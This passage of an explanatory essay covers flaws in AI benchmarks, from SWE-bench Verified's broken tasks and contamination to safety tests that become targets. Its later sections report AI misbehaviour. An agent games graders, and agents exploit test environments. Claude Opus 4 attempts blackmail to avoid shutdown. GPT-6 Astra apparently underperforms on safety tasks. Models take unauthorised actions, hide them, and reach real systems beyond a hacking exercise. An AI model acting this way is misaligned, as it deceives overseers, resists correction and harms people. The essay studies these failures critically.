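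The differences are larger for agents, which work through a scaffold, the software surrounding the model. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. A lead of that size between two companies' models may therefore come from the scaffold.

A model's score also depends on how testers access it. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 points between its own programming interface and the standard one. Several companies host each open-weight model, and Epoch AI found that some of them cut answers short or returned empty ones. One ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model does, so all three levels gave the same result. These faults were more common with newly released models, which testers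 most want to score quickly.

Grading rules can have a similar effect. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis began to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A", Meta's smaller Llama 4 model rose from 36 to 43 on its index, while the larger one, Maverick, rose by only one point. Developers also sometimes leave out questions. OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties. A score of 70% on 477 problems would be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on the other 23.

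A failed attempt to reproduce a company's score is therefore weak evidence of cheating. An outside researcher got a much lower score for OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified than OpenAI had reported, which led Reiter to suspect that the company gamed the benchmark. A different scaffold could explain such a gap without bad faith, though it would still make the published comparison with rivals unfair. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, avoids this problem by running every model in the same simple scaffold, as *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. But customers buy models together with their developers' own tools, and a simple scaffold may understate what those products can do.

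### Who relies on the scores

Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in September 2024 who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided not to. They included academics, policy analysts, company researchers and people who build products. Academics mostly accepted public benchmarks as a measure of progress, and said a new one could make a research area grow. People who worked on products or policy used the scores mainly to rule models out. They rarely chose a model on a high score alone, because the test differed too much from the work they had in mind. Many wrote their own tests instead.

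They had reason to be careful. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools at an American hospital, none of which performed as well as its measured accuracy against experts' labels suggested. Still, interviews with 19 people in one country, some of whom volunteered through social media, can't show how most corporate buyers choose. If these interviews are typical, a high rank helps a model get onto a buyer's shortlist and impresses journalists and investors, but doesn't close many sales by itself.

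### Rich laboratories and outsiders

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that benchmark culture is structurally unjust. Record scores bring prestige, citations and public trust, and as competitive models get more expensive, more of these rewards go to laboratories with industry money. Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they argue that this can harm smaller laboratories and neglected groups of users even if everyone involved acts defensibly.

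Branford and Kraft also describe less defensible behaviour. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, the set of very hard maths problems, and then used its score on them to promote o3. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, kept the funding secret until o3's announcement, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept its promise, but nothing in Branford and Kraft's account shows that it didn't, so their claim that such conduct "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" is too sweeping.

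The argument for public tests is that they help laboratories without a famous name. Hardy and colleagues credit the shared tasks of DARPA and IBM with making it easier for newcomers to enter the field. ImageNet's hidden labels let three researchers from Toronto win an argument they had been losing with reviewers. The Arena drew attention to the Chinese company DeepSeek before it became famous, according to a Bloomberg article cited by Singh and colleagues. Without public scores, buyers would depend more on reputation and advertising, which also favour large companies.

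Branford and Kraft's argument is mainly philosophical, and it doesn't compare the field with one that lacks benchmarks. The Arena's records support a narrower complaint, that large companies got more tests and more data from a contest that was supposed to treat everyone alike. Better rules could reduce that advantage without closing the contest. Singh and colleagues propose that the Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. With three equally good variants and the same 10-point error, the top score would be about 8 points too high instead of 20.

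## 2024 to 2026: the rise and retirement of a coding benchmark

Chatbot Arena's voters can prefer an answer for its length or its emoticons. A grading program can test code more strictly by running it and checking the result. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues used this method to build SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI later released a filtered version, SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of how well AI models program. Eighteen months after the release, OpenAI told other developers to stop using it.

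### From a bug report to a graded task

Open-source programmers do much of their work in public on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug files a report, called an issue. Someone then submits a fix, called a pull request, usually with small test programs that check whether it works. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the fix into the main code.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how this record becomes a graded task:

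1. The benchmark's makers pick an issue that a programmer has already fixed, and restore the code to its state before the fix.
2. The model gets the issue and the old code, but not the fix or its tests.
3. The model edits the code. Programmers call a set of edits a patch.
4. A grading program runs the tests that came with the human fix. They fail on the old code, so if they now pass, the model should have fixed the bug.
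5. The program also reruns tests that passed before, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

The model gets credit only if every test passes. In a good task from the algebra library SymPy, a function crashed when a user gave it the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test checks that the function returns that expression, so any working fix passes.

One flawed task came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning that the setting was obsolete, worded exactly as the maintainers had agreed in a later discussion, which the model couldn't see. A model that reasonably made the setting work instead would fail.

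OpenAI used SWE-bench to monitor risks from models that act on their own, so it worried that unfair tasks were making its models look weaker than they were. It recruited 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers looked at each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix. The filter removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

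GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Some of the increase came from easier tasks, since only 9% of the tasks in Verified would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 22% in the original. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the filter mainly removed impossible tasks.

The developers rated whether tests were too strict, but could report tests that were too lax only in a comment box. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that extra, automatically generated tests exposed 169 wrong patches that the grading program had counted as correct on Verified. OpenAI warned at launch that models had probably seen the tasks in training, because the projects were public.

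### A fixture of product launches

By early 2025 the leading models solved between 40% and 52% of Verified, and by August the record was 74.9%. The British programmer Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, calls SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that "the labs love to list in their model releases". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, reports that the scores also appeared in sales presentations and executive briefings, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

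A buyer could easily read too much into such a score, like the engineering director Ganhotra imagines, who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" and reorganises a team around the model. Of the original 2,294 tasks, 850 (37%) come from a single project, the web framework Django. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines of code.

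### The retirement

Progress then slowed. In the six months to February 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. It gave its o3 model 64 attempts at every task, selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for instance, looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. The official fix for one SymPy task addressed three issues, but the description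 included only one, so a model that fixed only that issue failed. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. Broken tasks are much more likely than sound ones to end up in such a group. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of all 500. Some of the 362 unaudited tasks may also have unfair tests, but o3 passed those tests consistently, so it would have had to pass any unfair ones by luck or memory. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, now marks the benchmark as flawed.

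OpenAI's second complaint was contamination. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, to find out what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the corrected line and its position in the file. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a one-sentence hint. Because GPT-5 had the official fixes and could have leaked them in its prompts, OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for leaks.

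These examples show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. Some of what the models remembered is also ordinary expertise. GPT-5.2 passed one Django task because it knew that a later version had added a certain parameter. A human Django specialist might know that too, but it wouldn't help with a company's private code.

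Older coding tests had shown similar signs. Ganhotra cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found a gap of 32% to 62.5% in models' performance between the questions most and least similar to their training data. Common kinds of question may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

Scores on Verified kept rising after OpenAI rejected it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0%, according to Morph, a company that sells access to coding models. That score means it failed 25 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 25 were among the 82 flawed tasks, Fable 5 passed at least 57 tasks that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. Either the engineers had been too pessimistic about many of them, or the model guessed or had memorised requirements it was not shown. Anthropic had disclosed in a footnote to an earlier model's launch that its memorisation checks flagged some of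 the benchmark's problems.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to it as well. Deng and colleagues had designed it to correct the older benchmark's weaknesses. Every task needs at least ten lines of changes, and the average official fix has 107 lines in four files. People rewrote the descriptions, and listed the function names that the tests expect. The 1,865 tasks fall into three sets:

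| Set | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects bought from start-ups | Scale AI |

The open-source projects all use "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected the legal risk to keep companies from training on the code. OpenAI still found some contamination in Pro, though less than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. A note accompanying OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 mentions evidence of memorisation on Pro.

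The record on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two scores come from very different tests. Scale AI measured the 23.3% with GPT-5 in 2025, limiting each attempt to $2 and 50 turns, which it said held back the models' performance. It later removed the cost limit and allowed up to 250 turns, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* now lists GPT-5 at 41.8%. That entry also uses a higher reasoning setting, but the same change added less than a point on the commercial tasks. Most of GPT-5's 18.5-point rise therefore probably came from the looser limits.

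The 80.3% is Anthropic's June 2026 figure for Claude Fable 5, according to Wombatech, and Anthropic used its own scaffold. The best score on Scale AI's board, which doesn't include Fable 5, is 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) and the engineers' review found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro, five months after making it.

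These percentages are shares of all the public tasks, so they are comparable to Verified's 16%, not its 59.4%. So the benchmark that many people had adopted as the cleaner one seems to have had a larger share of broken tasks. But the July audit searched more widely and also counted tests that were too lax. The February audit would mostly have missed those because it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble passing. Without the tasks where engineers named lax tests as the main fault, Pro's share is about 25%.

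OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and an Anthropic model held the record on each when OpenAI rejected it. That is a reason to want independent audits, but not to dismiss OpenAI's. Anyone can compare the February examples with the public code, and Anthropic's footnote supports the finding about memorisation.

### Flaws that raise scores and flaws that lower them

| Flaw | What happens | Effect on the score |
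|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | A correct fix fails because a function has the wrong name | Lower |
| Missing requirement | The tests check for behaviour that the description left out | Lower |
| Misleading description | A model that follows the instructions fails | Lower |
| Low-coverage test | An incomplete fix passes | Higher |
| Contamination | The model remembers the fix | Higher |
| Poor isolation | The agent can interfere with its own grading | Higher |

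These errors can distort rankings. Suppose a benchmark has 84 fair tasks and 16 with a hidden requirement. Model A solves 76 of the fair tasks and none of the others. Model B solves 72 of the fair tasks, plus ten of the others because it has memorized their hidden requirements, so it wins by 82 to 76. An unfair task becomes a memory test once some models have seen the answer. The closer scores get to 100%, the more the ranking depends on such tasks, because most leading models already solve the fair ones.

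Findings differ somewhat on how often strict tests reject good work. METR had project maintainers examine patches that had failed Verified's tests, and they found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR's patches also came from ordinary failures, including those of weaker models, while OpenAI studied the tasks where unfair tests were most likely.

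Pro's two groups of reviewers differed on how common lax tests were. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. People have less reason to question a pass from a lax test than a failure from an unfair one.

Poor isolation can do more damage than any of these. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, published an audit of eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents and found that they generally did not keep the agent properly separated from the software that graded it. The team built an agent that attacked the grading instead of doing the work. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, the agent scored 100% or very nearly that on six benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth, without solving a single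 task.

The Berkeley agent was built only to cheat, so its results don't show that any published score is false. But agents taking ordinary tests sometimes try similar things. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, reports attempts to exploit the test environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs, despite several layers of checks against shortcuts. An earlier review, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found flaws in the construction of more than half of the agent benchmarks it covered, including one that gave credit to an agent that did nothing.

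### Fresh questions

A model can't have memorised the answer to a bug that was first reported after its training ended. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a program that continuously collects new issues and fixes from GitHub, sets up the software needed to run them and checks that the tests work. Its public leaderboard sorts the tasks by month, so anyone can compare a task's date with a model's. By June 2026 it had 860 tasks.

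The main drawback is noise. AI-Radar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in the January 2026 batch. The same model solved 65.3% of the 57 tasks in February's batch. A score on about 50 tasks has a standard error of roughly 7 points, and the difference between two such scores has one of nearly 10, so the 14-point rise could be luck. The organisers had also replaced a limit of 80 steps with a limit on the amount of text. They later switched to larger batches, such as 110 tasks for March to May, which reduces the standard error to less than 5 points but makes new models wait longer for a score.

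New questions also become less useful over time, since the next generation of models may train on them. And they don't solve the problem of tests that are too strict or too lax, because they come from the same kind of pull request as the old ones. Maintainers write the tests in those pull requests to check one particular fix rather than every possible fix.

Some researchers measure how much faster a patch makes a program, instead of only checking whether it works. This avoids some problems but creates others. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the official solutions of three such benchmarks on four types of cloud computer. On one benchmark, most solutions barely changed the running time, so only 11 of 140 met the benchmark's own standard for a real speed-up in every run. On the other two, 39 of 102 and 411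 of 498 met their benchmark's standard in every run. Eight AI systems appeared on the official leaderboards of both these benchmarks, and the two leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently.

### Private questions and audit trails

Truong and colleagues argued for private tests on theoretical grounds, and Scale AI's commercial set is one such test. It was expensive because Scale AI had to buy the code. With 276 tasks, its scores have margins of error of up to 6 points. Outsiders can't inspect the set, and OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks, so the private ones could have just as many faults.

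Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also have to publish how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, the checks for leaks, and a second score on only the cleaner tasks. Neither of OpenAI's audits would meet this standard, because OpenAI published its conclusions without labels for the individual tasks.

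This remedy takes the least effort for readers of a leaderboard, but it is one of the more laborious for its makers. In the July audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, which meant at least 1,430 reviews. A list of hidden requirements would also help the next model pass the unfair tasks, so the makers would have to repair or drop those tasks at the same time. In September 2026 Scale AI released a revised public set of 642 tasks, 89 fewer than before, according to Morph. If OpenAI's count of 200 to 249 broken tasks is right, Scale AI must have repaired or left in more than a hundred of them.

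Companies can also write their own tests and keep them secret. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no results for competitors and no details of how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have published results of this kind too. Such tests may be excellent for guiding a company's own research, because the questions are less likely to leak. But they are less convincing as advertising than the benchmarks they replace, because outsiders cannot read the questions and find faults, as they did with Verified.

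### How much of the rise was real?

A large part of the improvement was probably real, though less than the headline scores suggest. Models have scored much lower on fresh tasks. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% on Verified but 21.3% on SWE-rebench, according to Paper Notes' *SWE-rebench*. Claude Opus 4.5, which held the Verified record at 80.9%, solved 43.8% of the January 2026 batch in a table published by Wizwand. Memorization of Verified tasks, harder fresh tasks or a different scaffold could each explain such drops, and these comparisons can't separate the causes.

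AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six models were 1.3 points apart on Verified and nearly six points apart on fresh tasks, and treats the wider gap as a clue to how some of them got their scores. But with only 57 fresh tasks, six equally good models could easily be that far apart by chance.

Scale AI's results are better evidence because it tested the same models on public tasks and on tasks from private code. If developers had raised their scores mostly by training on the public tasks, the gap between public and private scores should have widened. The 2025 figures below come from Scale AI, and the 2026 figures come from Morph's copy of Scale AI's leaderboards.

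| Model | Year of test | Public tasks | Private tasks | Private score as a share of public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 91% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 84% |

The best private score kept pace, rising from 17.8% to 51.5% on code that had never been public. Part of this rise also came from the looser limits. Lifting them multiplied GPT-5's public score by about 1.8, and the same factor would have raised the 2025 private record to about 32%. Better models would then account for the remaining gain of about 20 points in less than a year, although this estimate is rough and the scaffold also changed.

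A model that passes the tests may still be unable to do a programmer's job. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

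Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Some didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. Measured this way, the models scored 24 points lower on average than on the automated tests.

The share of patches that maintainers would accept also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the automated tests. Of METR's 95 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 in mid-2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63 in September 2025, a gain of just under 30 points a year. So roughly a third of the apparent progress would not have shown up in the maintainers' verdicts. METR considers this weak evidence, because the difference is much smaller and no longer statistically significant when only record-setting models are counted. The agents also had a single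 attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the rejected patches.

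## 2024 to 2026: safety tests as targets

When a coding benchmark has broken tasks, customers may buy the wrong model. Faulty safety tests can do more harm, because leading developers use them to decide which models to release and with what safeguards.

### Thresholds and releases

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that lists dangers such as help with biological weapons, sets capability thresholds for them, and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. The companies rely on two kinds of test. Capability tests measure whether a model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks, so a low score counts in the model's favour. Alignment tests put the model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does.

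Safety concerns can delay a model's release. Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting.

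Reaching a threshold doesn't always stop a release. In November 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biology and AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI released the model anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

Anthropic's framework also leaves room for judgement. Its third version requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and lets its leaders and board veto a big advance at certain points. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the framework a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

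### Setting the exam and sitting it

The developer usually writes the safety tests, runs them, chooses the pass mark and interprets the result, and it has a product waiting to go on sale. A company advertising a coding model has good reason to look for the best scaffold, which can raise the score considerably. When the same company checks whether its model can automate dangerous research, it has a commercial reason to stop looking early, so it can understate the danger without faking anything.

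Developers can also change the thresholds that their models are tested against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes. Such changes can be justified. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. A saturated test can no longer show that a model falls below a threshold, because the model passes everything in it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was necessary or just convenient for the company.

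Companies do publish results that look bad for them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But a company has less to lose by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold when it can still sell that model.

Even an honest developer can choose the wrong measure and commit Kerr's folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would leave a person in crisis without help. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

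### Safetywashing

Some safety benchmarks may not measure safety separately from general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, weighted so that the models differed as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to get better safety scores.

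| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Pleasing human voters | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
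| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

GPQA appears here because researchers used it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the top three safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. A developer could train a larger model, report its higher scores on these safety benchmarks and call them progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not the developer intends to mislead.

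The choice of metric can have the same effect. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always assigns its answers a 60% probability and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that does the same at 90% scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores much better because it is right more often. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

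A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that can identify popular false beliefs may well mislead fewer people. But a better score on it is poor evidence that the developer's safety work, and not just a bigger model, made the difference. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. With 26 models, chance alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.4 in either direction, so the study can distinguish ETHICS from Discrim-Eval but provides little evidence about small differences. The models are also from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

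Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more than tests of behaviour do, though they warned against assuming this without measuring it. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, criticised behavioural tests used to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI said that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions.

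OpenAI later ran a test with such a control, giving GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities work. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety description and 16% under the capabilities description. Because the same model did both sets, general ability can't explain the gap. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically, and that it may have found the safety tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse them openly.

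### Training for the blackmail test

The best-known alignment test of 2025 gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The researchers had closed off gentler options, for example by telling the model that the chief executive was on a plane, so the figure does not indicate how the model behaves in everyday use.

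Anthropic then tried to train the behaviour away. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing so on Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
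| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers first generated about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a temptation much like those in the test. Training on them helped surprisingly little. The researchers then told the model to think carefully about its ethics while it wrote the examples, and removed that instruction before training. The new examples explained why the model behaved well, and training on them worked far better.

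The advice data was much less like the test. A user faced the dilemma, and the model only discussed it, without an email account or other tools. Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so advice alone was not enough.

They also ran a broader automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best.

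This is an unusually clean test of Goodhart's law. The researchers started from the same model and used two methods to bring it to about the same test score. If the score were an equally good guide to behaviour in both cases, the two models should have done about equally well in the audit. Leaked questions can't explain the difference, because Sonnet 4's initial training ended before Anthropic published the test. The result is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the causal effect, since the developer's action changed what the score meant. The cases of British monetary policy and ImageNet don't allow this comparison, because too much else was changing at the time.

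The experiment did not isolate the effect of similarity to the test, because the two sets of training data also differed in style and in how Claude revised the answers. The audit was Anthropic's own, and it would become a target too if the company kept using its results to choose training data. Anthropic's commercial models showed a similar pattern, though they differ from one another in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, almost never attempted blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

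Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on material that resembles a test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Broader teaching generalised better in another experiment, where training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers do not expect such methods to stop reward hacking when a model's other training encourages it.

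This matters because the companies cite these tests in release decisions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 relies partly on the claim that there was "little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". Kutasov and colleagues partly support that claim by reporting that Anthropic trained only two commercial models on the test-like scenarios, neither of them Opus 4.6.

### METR's review of October 2026

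In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". It had called the risk "very low" in February, as The Next Web notes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic argues in the report that the models probably lack strong abilities to act harmfully in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

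Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

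Limited capability can be enough to show that a model's risk is low, because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose the chance that a model has harmful aims could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, and the safeguards would fail half the time. If a model with such aims has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to carry them out, the overall risk is at most 0.015%. If a stronger model has a 1 in 2 chance, the risk is between 0.25% and 7.5%. A developer that can't narrow the 1% to 30% range therefore has to repeat the argument for every stronger model, and limited capability supports it less each time.

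METR had used similar reasoning in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, citing limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk of sabotage was low (METR, 2025). In May 2026 it reviewed a different claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, which drew on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In November, METR again found the risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

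Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and free tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

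### What imperfect tests still catch

People who run these tests reply that finding some dangers is better than finding none. The blackmail test supports their argument. It led Anthropic to discover that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, with hardly any tool use, and the company changed the training.

Outsiders have found problems too. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published the finding in August 2026, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October. Anthropic also searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by its models during tests and found three. It found a fourth after gathering more transcripts to share with METR, according to its *An alignment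 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

This reply works better for failed tests than for passed ones. A single failure shows that a model can misbehave. If a model behaves well in all of 100 runs, its true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 3%, and its rate in other situations remains unknown. Several later Claude models scored zero on the original blackmail test, but researchers who wrote new scenarios in the summer of 2026 soon found other failures in models from several developers. In one scenario, Exame reports, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11.

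Even a new scenario may fail to reveal bad behaviour if the model recognises it as a test, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, but their results on most alignment tests were similar. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, similar results could hide worse behaviour in use.

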